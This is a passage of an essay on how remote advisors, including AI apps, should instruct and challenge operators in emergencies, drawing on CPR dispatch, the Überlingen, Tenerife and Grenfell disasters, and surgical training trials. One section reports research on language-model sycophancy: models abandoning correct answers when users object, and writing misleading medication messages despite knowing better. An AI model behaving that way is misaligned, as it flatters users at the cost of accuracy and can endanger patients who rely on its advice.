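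Even so, Bray and colleagues strongly recommend that call-takers ask for compressions alone when an adult seems to be in cardiac arrest, though the evidence is of low certainty. The American Heart Association (2025) agrees about adults but tells call-takers to include breaths for children, whose hearts usually stop because their breathing has failed. For a bystander without a call-taker who is "trained, able, and willing", Bray and colleagues suggest breaths as well. Giving the least skilled rescuers the simplest instruction may be worse for a few patients, such as those whose hearts stopped for lack of oxygen, but it may also lead more callers to give compressions.

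*Evaluation of telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation recommendations for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* found that patients had almost the same odds of survival whether or not the call met the association's time targets. The adjusted odds ratios were 1.01 for recognizing the arrest and 0.99 for the first compression, where 1 means no difference. Because the comparison was not randomized, it can't show that delay is harmless, but it does suggest that speed is a poor measure of how well a call was handled.

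The trials support brief instructions more directly than firm ones. Both scripts told the caller what to do, and nobody randomly assigned callers to a call-taker who offered options, which few ethics boards would allow.

### Defibrillators that speak

The public defibrillator, the box on the wall of an airport or gym, is a simple machine that gives firm instructions in an emergency. It treats certain fatal heart rhythms with an electric shock. When someone opens it, a recorded voice tells her to stick two pads on the patient's bare chest, then warns everyone not to touch him while the machine analyzes his heart rhythm. If a shock could help, the voice tells her to stand clear and press a flashing button. If not, the button does nothing, and the voice tells her to continue CPR.

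The machine therefore makes the medical decision, and the operator can't override it if it withholds a shock. Its pads measure the heart rhythm far better than she could. On many models she still has to press the button to deliver a shock, because only she can check whether anyone is touching the patient.

Novices can follow such prompts. Gundry, Comess and colleagues (1999), in *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals in the Use of an Automated External Defibrillator*, gave a defibrillator to 15 children in a mock cardiac arrest. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock, against 67 seconds for paramedics and emergency technicians, and all of them placed the pads acceptably and stayed clear of the dummy. A quiet test is easier than a real collapse, but the 23-second gap is still small.

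Bray and colleagues advise call-takers to ask whether a defibrillator is at hand and to help the caller use it. The caller may then get instructions from both the call-taker and the defibrillator. These will usually agree, but in aviation a person and a machine once gave conflicting instructions.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, two aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona, carrying 69 people, most of them schoolchildren. The other was a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation described what happened in its *Investigation Report* (2004).

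A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working at two desks because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were servicing the radar system, so it no longer gave a visual warning when aircraft came too close. The main phone lines were also down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens but could not reach Zurich by phone.

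Both aircraft carried TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, calculates from the replies when each will be closest, and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one is about to come too close. The units on the two aircraft also exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
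| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic nearby |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's crew obey |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS orders, again tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not take it in |
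| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the system's instruction to climb, but the more senior pilots kept descending, as the controller had told them to. Both aircraft were still descending when they collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes.

The Tupolev's crew ignored TCAS when it was right, but their conflicting rules make it harder to blame them. Their operations manual put the controller's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional aid, while other documents told pilots to follow it. The investigators found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller had also spoken first, and the crew had already begun to descend when the TCAS order to climb came.

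Either the controller's order or the TCAS order could have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed below it, and if both crews had followed TCAS, they would have moved apart. The planes collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after a similar conflict seventeen months earlier.

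### Why pilots now obey the machine

The investigators recommended that pilots be required to immediately follow any TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even if a controller says otherwise. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, adopted this rule in 2003. Pilots may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft.

This rule is specific and depends on conditions that few other advisors meet. It does not prove that humans in general should yield to machines in an emergency, though people sometimes cite it for that.

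TCAS has a very narrow task. It doesn't deal with the route, the weather or a sick passenger, and it directs pilots for no more than a minute or so. Its sensors also suit that task. It measures the other aircraft's distance and altitude about once a second, while a controller's radar picture updates more slowly and pilots at night may see only a light. It also announces when the danger has passed.

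Coordination between the two aircraft matters most. Each crew knows only its own order, so a pilot who improvises may steer into the path of one who is obeying. Each crew relies on the other to obey, so a rule that let each captain choose would bring back the risk of conflicting maneuvers that it was meant to prevent.

A phone app that tells the rifleman to tighten a tourniquet only partly meets these conditions. The task is narrow enough, but the app relies mainly on a frightened man's description of the wound, and no second app is giving advice that depends on his obedience. If a medic crawls over and tells him to do something else, he should listen to the medic, who can see the casualty. The controller in Zurich had no such useful view of the aircraft. The lesson of Überlingen still applies in one respect: somebody must decide before the emergency whose order counts, because the rifleman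 can't work that out while two voices are shouting at him.

### Grenfell Tower and the order to stay put

A firm order can also stay in place after the facts behind it have changed. In the early hours of June 14, 2017, a fire that killed 72 people broke out in a fourth-floor kitchen of Grenfell Tower, a 24-story block of flats in west London. For much of the night, call-takers told residents who phoned for help to stay in their flats.

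"Stay put" was a reasonable rule for most fires in British tower blocks. Each flat is supposed to contain a fire long enough for firefighters to put it out, so people elsewhere in the building are safer in their own flats than on a smoky staircase, and Grenfell had only one staircase. But the tower's new cladding was combustible. The fire got out through the kitchen window, climbed the outside of the building and reached the top before 1:30 a.m. It then entered flat after flat.

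The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) concluded that the fire brigade could and should have ordered an evacuation between 1:30 and 1:50, and that this would probably have saved lives. The control room began telling callers to leave at about 2:35, and the commander at the tower formally revoked the "stay put" advice at 2:47. According to the inquiry, the brigade believed in "stay put" so strongly that abandoning it was almost unthinkable.

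The call-takers could not see the tower, and they learned late or not at all where the fire had spread. Some assured callers that firefighters were on the way without knowing whether anyone could reach them. Callers were describing smoke and flames in places where there should have been none if the rule held. Each of those calls was evidence that the compartments had failed, but the brigade had no reliable way to combine the reports and pass them to the person who could change the order.

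Defenders of firm instruction reply that the mistake was failing to update and revoke the advice, and the inquiry's findings largely support them. Giving people in a burning building a list of options would not have helped them either. At 1:40, residents needed another firm order, this time to get out. The brigade had also had a warning in 2009, when six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block where call-takers had told residents to stay. The inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) blamed years of weak management for the brigade's failure to learn from that fire or to prepare for a large number of calls from one building.

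The reply is right but incomplete, because whoever gives the order has to know which fact it rests on, keep checking that fact, and be willing to believe an untrained caller who reports that it is no longer true. An advisor that treats every objection as panic will dismiss valid ones. An AI advisor could in principle compare hundreds of calls within seconds and notice that smoke had appeared on ten floors, but it could also repeat an outdated rule to hundreds of people at once. Until someone has shown that an AI advisor can reliably notice such changes, each order should include the conditions for abandoning it, as in "Stay in the flat, but get out if smoke comes in and the stairs are passable."

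### How to word an instruction

Most advice on wording is to give one action at a time, in words the operator already knows. Choosing those words is harder than it looks, because experts disagree about which words are plain.

In *Effects of standardized language on remote ultrasound-guided percutaneous nephrolithotomy training*, Denisov, Castro-Olmo and colleagues (2023) tested a standard vocabulary with 15 trainee urologists. Each trainee had five minutes to guide a needle into a mannequin's kidney by ultrasound, while a teacher in another room gave directions by video. One group had pictures of the movements labeled with standard terms, which the teacher also used. The other group had the same pictures without labels, and the teacher used everyday words such as "up". Both groups needed two attempts on average. Trainees with the standard terms reached the target in an average of 170 seconds,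 against 204 for the others, but that comparison included only 13 trainees, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trainees' comments are more useful than the times. One trainee in the everyday-language group did not know what "below" meant when told to put the needle "below" the probe. But the junior trainees benefited less from the standard terms, since a word like "caudal" (toward the feet) helps only people who have learned it. For the rifleman, "toward his feet" is better than "down" or "caudal". Even with the best vocabulary, trainees could not tell which of the kidney's small chambers the teacher meant, and wanted him to be able to draw on the screen.

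A short order can leave out something essential. Cristofari, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Teaching and learning robotic surgery at the dual console*, filmed a senior surgeon in Switzerland telling a trainee to add a simple stitch "on the white part". The surgeon thought this needed no explanation, but the trainee had to ask whether to do it now and which kind of stitch to use. The trainee could work out the reason herself, but not the timing or the technique, so an advisor short of time should give those before the reason. The surgeon stopped correcting small inefficiencies so that the trainee would learn to notice them, but said she would always repeat a warning that affected the patient's safety.

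TCAS used to tell pilots "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when they should climb or descend less steeply. Some pilots did the reverse. A later version of the software says "Level off, level off", which states the intended result and is hard to get backwards.

Instructions for physical tasks often need to describe how to position the body as well as what to do. In the simulation described in *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, students seemed to do better compressions when the call-taker told them to kneel beside the chest, keep their arms vertical and pivot from the hips. Some stopped too early when the call-taker went quiet, and encouragement such as "keep going" helped them continue. These were observations, not results from a controlled comparison. Video might also help, because the call-taker can correct what he sees. *Outcomes of audio-instructed and video-instructed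 dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* found that 22.3 percent of patients survived to leave the hospital with video instructions and 10.7 percent with audio alone. That result came from only two clinical studies, and a doubling of survival is suspiciously large. Part of the difference may arise because callers who can manage a video call may well have a second person beside them.

How much detail to give is a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues built a virtual-reality exercise that adjusts the detail as the trainee works. A novice doctor has about three minutes to treat a patient after thyroid surgery, as blood collects in the neck and presses on the windpipe. At first the display shows only the goal, such as removing the blood clot. If the trainee hesitates for too long, it spells out the next step, such as taking the strips off the wound. If the trainee still does nothing,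 arrows show where to act. Senior surgeons had asked for gradual help so that trainees would not come to depend on it.

In a randomized test with 26 novices, nine of the 13 who had the system's help finished in time, compared with two of the 13 who had none. However, the help also included breathing cues, quieter background noise and encouragement from a virtual nurse. It varied with each trainee's answers to a questionnaire, and some trainees got no procedural guidance. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the step-by-step prompts.

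Starting with the goal suits a trainee who has learned the procedure and needs to practice recalling it. The rifleman has nothing to recall, so if the app said "stop the bleeding," he would only lose seconds hesitating. The app should begin by telling him the exact movement, then say less once he is managing. It also has to interpret his pauses, because over an earpiece it can't track his hands the way the virtual reality system tracks the trainee's. He may be silent because he is stuck or because he is twisting the rod with all his strength.

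## The view that the advisor should challenge a mistaken operator

An advisor can challenge a mistake and still leave the decision to the operator. Supporters of this view accept much of what surgeons have written in their guidelines about who is in charge, but they add that an advisor with good reason to think the operator is about to cause serious harm must tell her so plainly, and repeat the warning if she doesn't seem to have taken it in.

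A challenge only gives the operator one more sentence to hear, and she can still go ahead, whereas a severed bile duct or a tenfold overdose may be impossible to put right. She is also badly placed to catch the mistake herself, while an advisor who isn't doing the task has attention to spare. American ambulance clinicians interviewed for *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) described the tunnel vision that comes with stress, when close attention to one urgent task makes them miss other things.

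Accountability, which surgeons cite as a reason for deference, also supports the duty to challenge a mistaken operator. A surgeon who will have to answer for the result is entitled to know that her advisor thinks she is cutting the wrong structure. If the advisor hides its doubts out of respect for her authority, she has to decide without information she would have wanted. The duty covers only serious errors, so a clumsy bandage that works doesn't justify an interruption.

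### The Tenerife collision

The steeper the authority gradient, the harder it is to correct the person at the top. Aviation's best-known example is the collision of two Boeing 747s on the Spanish island of Tenerife on March 27, 1977. It killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*.

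A bomb at another airport had diverted a KLM jet and a Pan Am jet to Tenerife, where parked aircraft blocked the taxiway. Both jets had to taxi along the runway, in drifting cloud that hid them from the control tower. The KLM jet reached the far end first and turned around to take off. "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance," the copilot told the captain, meaning permission from air traffic control. The captain told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them the route to fly after takeoff, but not permission to take off. The captain opened the throttles while the copilot was still reading the route back.

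The controller told KLM to stand by, just as the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two calls overlapped and produced a whistle in the KLM cockpit. A few seconds later, the Pan Am crew's promise to report when they had left the runway came through more clearly. The KLM flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain didn't catch this, so the engineer asked again. "Oh, yes," the captain answered emphatically. Neither the engineer nor the copilot objected further, and the planes collided about 13 seconds later.

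The Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's "great prestige" may have made it hard for his colleagues to imagine such a mistake. They could only infer this, since everyone on the KLM plane had died. The authority gradient was only one of several causes. The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), from Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, also cited worsening visibility, overlapping radio calls, the copilot's ambiguous phrase "we are now at take-off", and strict Dutch limits on working hours that might have forced the captain to abandon the flight.

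The FAA faults the flight engineer for not insisting, but his wording probably mattered too. The copilot had earlier told the captain what was missing, and the captain waited. The engineer instead asked a question, which the captain could settle with a confident wrong answer. The comparison is imperfect because waiting before the plane was rolling was easier than stopping it afterwards. At Überlingen, a copilot also pointed out the order to climb, but his seniors kept descending.

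### Graded assertiveness

In the early 1980s, airlines began responding to Tenerife and other accidents with crew resource management programs, which train crews in communication, leadership and decision making. Junior crew learn to voice doubts, and captains learn to invite and act on them. Hospitals later adapted the programs.

One of the skills is *graded assertiveness*, a fixed sequence of increasingly firm statements, typically with four levels. The table applies these levels to the flight engineer's problem. He actually said the first line, but the others are invented.

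| Level | What the speaker does | What the flight engineer could have said |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks a question or drops a hint | "Is he not clear, then?" |
| 2 | States the concern | "I think Pan Am is still on the runway." |
| 3 | Proposes something else | "Let's stop and check with the tower." |
| 4 | Demands a stop | "Captain, stop the takeoff now." |

Starting with the mildest line lets a speaker who is wrong find out with little harm done, and it spares the listener's pride, but it takes time. With 13 seconds left, the engineer needed to go straight to the last line, so anyone who learns the sequence also has to learn when to skip most of it.

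Many hospitals teach a shorter version built on three phrases, which are "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "This is a safety issue", each said with the reason. The phrases work mainly because colleagues have learned them too, so a surgeon who hears the third knows that the nurse wants everyone to stop. They would mean less to a rifleman who had never heard them. "I'm uncomfortable" is also an odd thing for an app to say, and "He could bleed to death" is more informative.

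The *two-challenge rule* covers what to do when an objection is ignored. If the first objection gets no proper answer, the speaker must raise it again. If the second also fails, the speaker goes to someone with the power to intervene or, in a cockpit, takes over the controls. An app on a phone can only call another person or defer to the operator.

### Whether people speak up, and whether anyone listens

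The evidence that training changes behavior is patchy. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) describe the results of earlier efforts to promote speaking up as inconsistent. They tested Canadian respiratory therapy and paramedicine students who had practiced speaking up in a teaching lab about two weeks earlier. Each student assisted an actor playing a senior doctor, who kept trying to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin long after this would have become dangerous for a real patient. Beforehand, some students wrote about the harm that can follow when a student stays silent, and the rest wrote about a neutral topic, such as a favorite vacation.

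Only a direct challenge counted, such as telling the doctor to stop, because a superior can easily dismiss a hint. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a review of research on obedience in hospitals, reports that 38 of the 59 students challenged the doctor directly and that the writing exercise had no significant effect. For some students, an actress played the patient's distraught sister to increase their mental load. Those students challenged the doctor more often, although the researchers had asked whether the added load would make them more obedient. Perhaps it helped that the sister was also questioning him.

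Even qualified staff can follow a mistaken order. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 pediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect order for a heart-rhythm drug, and half of the teams followed it.

Crew members in real cockpits speak up more often than these simulations might suggest. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examines transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents. In all but two, a crew member had pointed out a hazard. Crews listened less to junior members than to captains. On one flight, the engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the others were looking for a strobe light, and the plane stalled and crashed. After crew resource management was introduced, crews listened better but voiced fewer concerns, and both changes appeared only at airlines from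 countries where people are less accepting of hierarchy.

These recordings all come from accidents, so they leave out the flights where speaking up prevented one. They show that speaking up is often too late or not enough, but not that it is useless. Listening seems to matter at least as much. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, examined 45 transcripts from crashes and near misses. Good listeners acted on a warning or worked out what it meant, while poor ones dismissed it or gave it a token reply. Pandolfo's doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (2025), which includes an analysis of 412 incidents, found that listening helped teams regain an accurate picture of what was happening, which made the incidents less severe.

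An advisor should not accept "yeah, okay" as an answer. It can ask a question the operator can answer only by looking, such as whether fresh blood is coming through the dressing.

### When the remote voice has the higher standing

The person who speaks up usually has lower standing than the person they challenge, but a remote advisor may have higher standing than the operator. The operator can then take its objection as an order, even when the objection is mistaken.

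In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues tested how nurses respond to an improper order from a doctor they can't see. A "Dr. Smith" phoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the daily maximum on its label. The hospital did not allow telephone orders for medication, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. The caller said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the order in about ten minutes.

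According to Simply Psychology, 21 of the 22 nurses went to give the drug, which was actually a harmless placebo, and an observer stopped them. About half of the 21 had not noticed the overdose, and the others assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. When the researchers described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would refuse.

Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 under more ordinary conditions, and found far less obedience.

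| | Hofling, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | Someone using the name of a doctor they knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar, because the researchers had invented it | Valium, which the nurses knew well |
| Colleagues to consult | None at hand | Available |
| Nurses who went to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Three conditions changed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered, and both samples were small. Still, a nurse who knows the effects of too much Valium has a reason to refuse, and a colleague can confirm her doubts. The rifleman is much more like Hofling's nurses because he doesn't know the treatment, can't check the advisor's credentials, and has nobody to ask. A medic working with a partner is closer to the 1977 nurses.

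People are sometimes less likely to obey orders given from a distance. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, a researcher told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, and they obeyed less when he gave his orders by phone. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 volunteers, and found that the researcher's distance and how directive he was both influenced obedience. Hofling's caller had an advantage over Milgram's researcher, because nurses on a hospital ward normally give the drugs a doctor orders.

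Remote colleagues can also overrule the person on the scene in ordinary work. One paramedic told Hou and colleagues about wanting a helicopter for a critically ill patient in a remote area, but another paramedic, who had not arrived yet and was hearing the findings secondhand, said not to send one.

### Where an AI stands on the gradient

An AI advisor has no settled rank. A medic may treat it as a tool and ignore it, as drivers ignore a seat-belt chime. A rifleman may assume it is always right and follow it even when it is wrong, as people have done with faulty machines before. The advisor may also find it hard to tell whether someone is ignoring it or trusting it too much.

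Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, analyzed chats from 37 teams, each with two people and the AI model GPT-4o. Each team had 20 minutes to solve a problem about surviving on the Moon. They scored how much the next few messages echoed each idea, and how often teammates replied with endorsements such as "good idea". People's ideas averaged 0.11 for echoes and 0.84 for endorsements, while the AI's averaged 0.05 and 0.25.

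Choi and Nixon suggest that people often accepted the AI's contributions without much discussion, but people may equally have ignored them. The measures can't distinguish between these explanations, because they failed to identify an ignored speaker in simulated conversations. Another limitation is that GPT-4o is now an old model. An operator's silence after advice could mean that she accepted it or ignored it, so an advisor that needs to know which has to ask her what she is about to do.

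Some of the 25 ambulance clinicians interviewed by Hou and colleagues suggested an AI that double-checks the drug and dose before a tired clinician gives it. The researchers don't report how many suggested this, and they had asked the clinicians to imagine an AI that was always right, which makes the idea more attractive than it would be in practice. Eleven of the 25 worried about losing their autonomy, and one paramedic feared that crews would become "just bodies that move other bodies around". A tool that checks their work leaves the thinking to the crew, which may be part of its appeal.

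Challenging a mistaken operator only helps if the advisor doesn't back down when the operator disagrees. However, language models are known for *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. This is partly because developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three leading models of the time questions in mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers to suit the user in 58 percent of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15 percent of all cases a model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

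In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five models to write messages telling people to avoid one drug and take another, although both names referred to the same medicine. The models could match the names correctly, yet some wrote the misleading message every time. The better models refused far more often when the researchers told them that they could refuse and should recall the facts first. All five models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that a model can have the information it needs to object and still comply.

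Developers can reduce sycophancy without making the advisor stubborn if they treat changing its assessment and deferring to the operator as separate decisions. The advisor should change its assessment in response to new facts, but not because the operator has a higher rank, gets annoyed or repeats herself more loudly. It may still help her do what she has chosen, as long as it doesn't pretend to agree.

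### An argument about a tourniquet

Suppose the rifleman tightened the tourniquet forty minutes ago and the bleeding stopped. His comrade is pale and confused, which suggests heavy blood loss, and is begging him to take the strap off. The rifleman has heard that you should loosen a tourniquet now and then to let blood back into the leg. This advice is outdated and dangerous. He tells the app that he is going to loosen the strap for a minute.

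The app first asks, "Why do you want to loosen it?" His answer could show that the app is wrong. If a medic has just packed the wound and told him to try, the app should find that out now and help him do it carefully. But he answers that the leg is going cold and his friend can't stand the pain.

Neither fact makes it safer to loosen the tourniquet, so the app says: "A cold leg is normal with a tourniquet. If you loosen it, he may start bleeding again, and he has already lost a lot of blood." The rifleman says he will only loosen it for a minute.

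The app now suggests something else. "Leave it tight. He's very unlikely to lose the leg in forty minutes. Keep him covered and warm, and keep talking to him." The rifleman swears and reaches for the rod. "Stop," the app says. "Don't touch the rod. He could bleed to death."

All this takes perhaps half a minute. If he had been turning the rod when he first spoke, the app should have said "Stop" before asking the question.

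If the radio is working again, the app should call a doctor as soon as its second objection fails to persuade the rifleman. It should tell the doctor that the patient has a thigh wound, is pale and confused, and has had a tourniquet on for forty minutes, which the rifleman wants to loosen. The rifleman may accept advice from a person that he wouldn't accept from a phone. The doctor may also decide that the app is wrong.

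If nobody answers and he still insists, the app defers to him. It tells him to keep hold of the rod, watch the wound and tighten the strap again at the first sign of blood. It also records the time, its objection and his reason. Whoever treats the casualty next needs to know when he loosened the strap, and the objection and reason can help investigators work out later whether he or the app was mistaken.

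Keeping a record can also be dangerous. Nine of the 25 clinicians whom Hou and colleagues interviewed brought up liability. If an army uses the log mainly to punish people who overrode the app, a soldier may obey a bad objection to stay out of trouble, even though the decision is officially his.

### Alarm fatigue, distraction and arguments at the wrong moment

Critics worry about *alarm fatigue*, the habit of ignoring warnings after too many false ones. In a hypothetical 1,000 steps, operators make 20 serious mistakes, and the advisor objects to 18 of them. If it also objects to 5 percent of the 980 correct steps, it raises 49 false objections, and nearly three out of four of its objections are wrong. Operators would soon learn to ignore it. If it objects to only 0.5 percent of the correct steps, it raises about five false objections, and almost four out of five of its objections are right.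 When mistakes are rare, a developer may have to let the advisor miss a few to limit false objections.

Even a correct objection takes attention away from the patient. Fifteen of the 25 ambulance clinicians feared that AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their attention. Hou and colleagues suggest that in the most urgent cases, such as cardiac arrest, an AI should collect data in the background and give no prompts that the crew would have to evaluate. Taken literally, this would stop the AI from warning a tired paramedic who is drawing up the wrong dose. People who think the advisor should challenge mistakes can still accept most of the suggestion. During a cardiac arrest, the advisor would not question ordinary choices, and would warn the crew only if a mistake would probably kill or maim someone and there was still time to prevent it. It should give the warning aloud, because the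 crew's eyes are already busy.

An argument can also do more harm than the mistake that started it. While the advisor and operator argue about a step, it stays unfinished, and a half-finished step may be worse than either plan. One solution is to let the advisor object a couple of times, then have it help with the operator's plan. Another is to agree on a way to pause before the work begins.

Butt, Trichet and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Role of Surgical Telementoring in the Acquisition of Surgical Skills*, describe such a pause in the protocol for a Norwegian trial. Trainee surgeons remove gallbladders while a human mentor watches remotely by video. When the mentor says an agreed "stop word", the trainee stops operating. The mentor asks the trainee to identify the problem, explains the reason for the next move, and then gives the instruction, which the trainee repeats back. If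 the anatomy is unclear, the mentor can draw on a still image. After the trainee tries the move, the mentor judges whether the trainee can safely continue or the experienced surgeon in the room should take over.

With a stop word, the trainee doesn't have to guess whether the mentor is thinking aloud or seriously alarmed, and the mentor explains while nobody is cutting. The pilot has no results yet and was planned with only five trainees in each group. It won't isolate the effect of the stop word either, because the trainees with remote mentors also get structured coaching that the others don't.

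A stop word also works only when it is safe to pause. A surgeon can usually hold still for a minute during a planned gallbladder operation, and the rifleman can safely take his hand off a tight tourniquet while the app explains. But a caller giving CPR can't safely stop to listen, so the call-taker has to correct her while she keeps pushing.

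## The view that AI should advise a human expert, who then guides the operator

Some people think a human expert, such as a doctor, should be involved from the start rather than called in partway through a disagreement between the AI and the operator. In their design, the AI sends its measurements and suggestions to the expert, who decides what to do with them, and the operator hears only from the expert.

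A trauma surgeon is much more likely than the rifleman to notice that a fluent instruction is nonsense, so she can stop it before it reaches him. She can also adapt a correct instruction, because she can hear that he is panicking and guess that he doesn't know the word "proximal". Unlike the app, she could also lose her license if the advice is bad.

The AI makes up for some of the expert's weaknesses in return. It can track a pulse for six hours without getting tired or looking away. The operator also hears only one voice, unlike the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen. Sycophancy is less of a danger because an angry, insistent operator is arguing with a person, although the AI may still agree too readily with the expert.

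The argument assumes that experts improve on what the AI gives them, and that they do it fast enough.

### The McGill surgical simulation trials

Researchers at McGill University have tested part of this with software called the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System. Students remove a virtual brain tumor using a suction instrument and forceps. Five times a second, the software compares how they handle the instruments, and the risk of bleeding and tissue damage, with expert performance. If a student strays too far from the expert level for a second, the software counts an error and can give a preset spoken instruction. It also scores each attempt from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

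In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (2024), Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues randomly divided 97 medical students into three groups. Everyone practiced five times, the first without help, and then removed a more realistic simulated tumor, also without help. One group of 33 heard the AI's instructions while they worked and watched clips of their errors afterwards. A neurosurgery resident, a doctor training in the specialty, coached another 32 in person and could demonstrate the technique. The last 32 saw only their scores after each attempt.

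On the fifth practice task, the AI group scored 0.33 points higher than the group with residents (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.49) and 0.27 higher than the group that only saw scores. On the realistic tumor, the groups did not differ significantly, averaging −0.23 with the AI, −0.26 with residents and −0.34 with scores only.

The residents could not see the software's measurements, which may explain their students' weaker practice scores. Those students pressed too hard with the forceps, and force is hard to judge by watching. The scoring also favored the AI group, because the same software did the coaching and the scoring. Two experts who did not know how each student had been taught rated the groups almost equally, giving the AI group 4.30 out of 7 and the residents' group 4.11. However, their exact ratings agreed little better than chance.

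Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, then let residents see when the software detected an error. In their trial of 87 students, one group heard the AI's voice. In the second group, a resident saw a colored signal and read the AI's exact words aloud. In the third, a resident saw the same signals but could explain the problem in any way that seemed useful.

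| | AI's voice | Resident reading out the AI's words | Resident adapting the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 | 29 | 28 |
| Fifth practice task, compared with the AI's voice | – | 0.23 higher | 0.26 higher |
| Average score on the realistic tumor | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

On the realistic tumor, average scores were 0.20 points higher with adapted instruction than with the AI's voice (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34) and 0.18 points higher than with the read-out words (0.03 to 0.32). All three averages were still closer to a novice's level than to an expert's.

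The students had no help with that tumor, so their performance on it showed what they had learned. An operator in the field has an advisor throughout, so the practice tasks are a closer comparison. On those tasks, the two groups with a resident had similar overall scores, although the students with adapted instruction kept the risk of bleeding lower. Adapting the message may therefore matter more for teaching a skill than for getting someone through one procedure.

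Adapted instruction was also more demanding. Students who received it rated the mental load from the task's difficulty 0.56 points higher on a five-point scale than students who heard the AI's voice. They also reported more frustration and similar emotions afterwards, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. In the 2024 trial, the AI group reported more load from the way the instruction was presented than the residents' group did (1.19 against 1.13 out of 5), but the difference was too small to matter much.

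Together, the trials suggest that an expert with the AI's data does better than either the expert or the AI alone, but neither trial compared all three. One resident gave all the adapted instruction, so the result may partly reflect one good teacher. Both trials tested how students learn on a simulator, not live guidance during patient care.

The wider research does not settle the matter. Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, combined three trials with 281 students and found no significant difference in skill between those taught by AI and those taught by humans. Mental load was slightly lower with AI, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. But the two trials that used the McGill score had opposite results, so their average means little. One of the groups counted as human-taught was also made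 up of the students whose residents only read out the AI's words. Much of the remaining research is weak, and *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* rates 21 of 36 studies as having a high risk of bias.

### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of this arrangement on real calls to Copenhagen's emergency service. The call-takers, most of them nurses, have to recognize a cardiac arrest before they can tell the caller how to give CPR. Software analyzed each conversation and updated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a random draw determined whether the call-taker saw an alert.

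| Confirmed cardiac arrests that the software flagged | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 318 | 336 |
| Call-taker recognized the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Call-taker started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was significant, even though the software flagged 85 percent of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, while call-takers recognized 77.5 percent. Its alerts appeared about 20 seconds before call-takers recognized the arrest, but call-takers missed 22 arrests with the alert on their screens.

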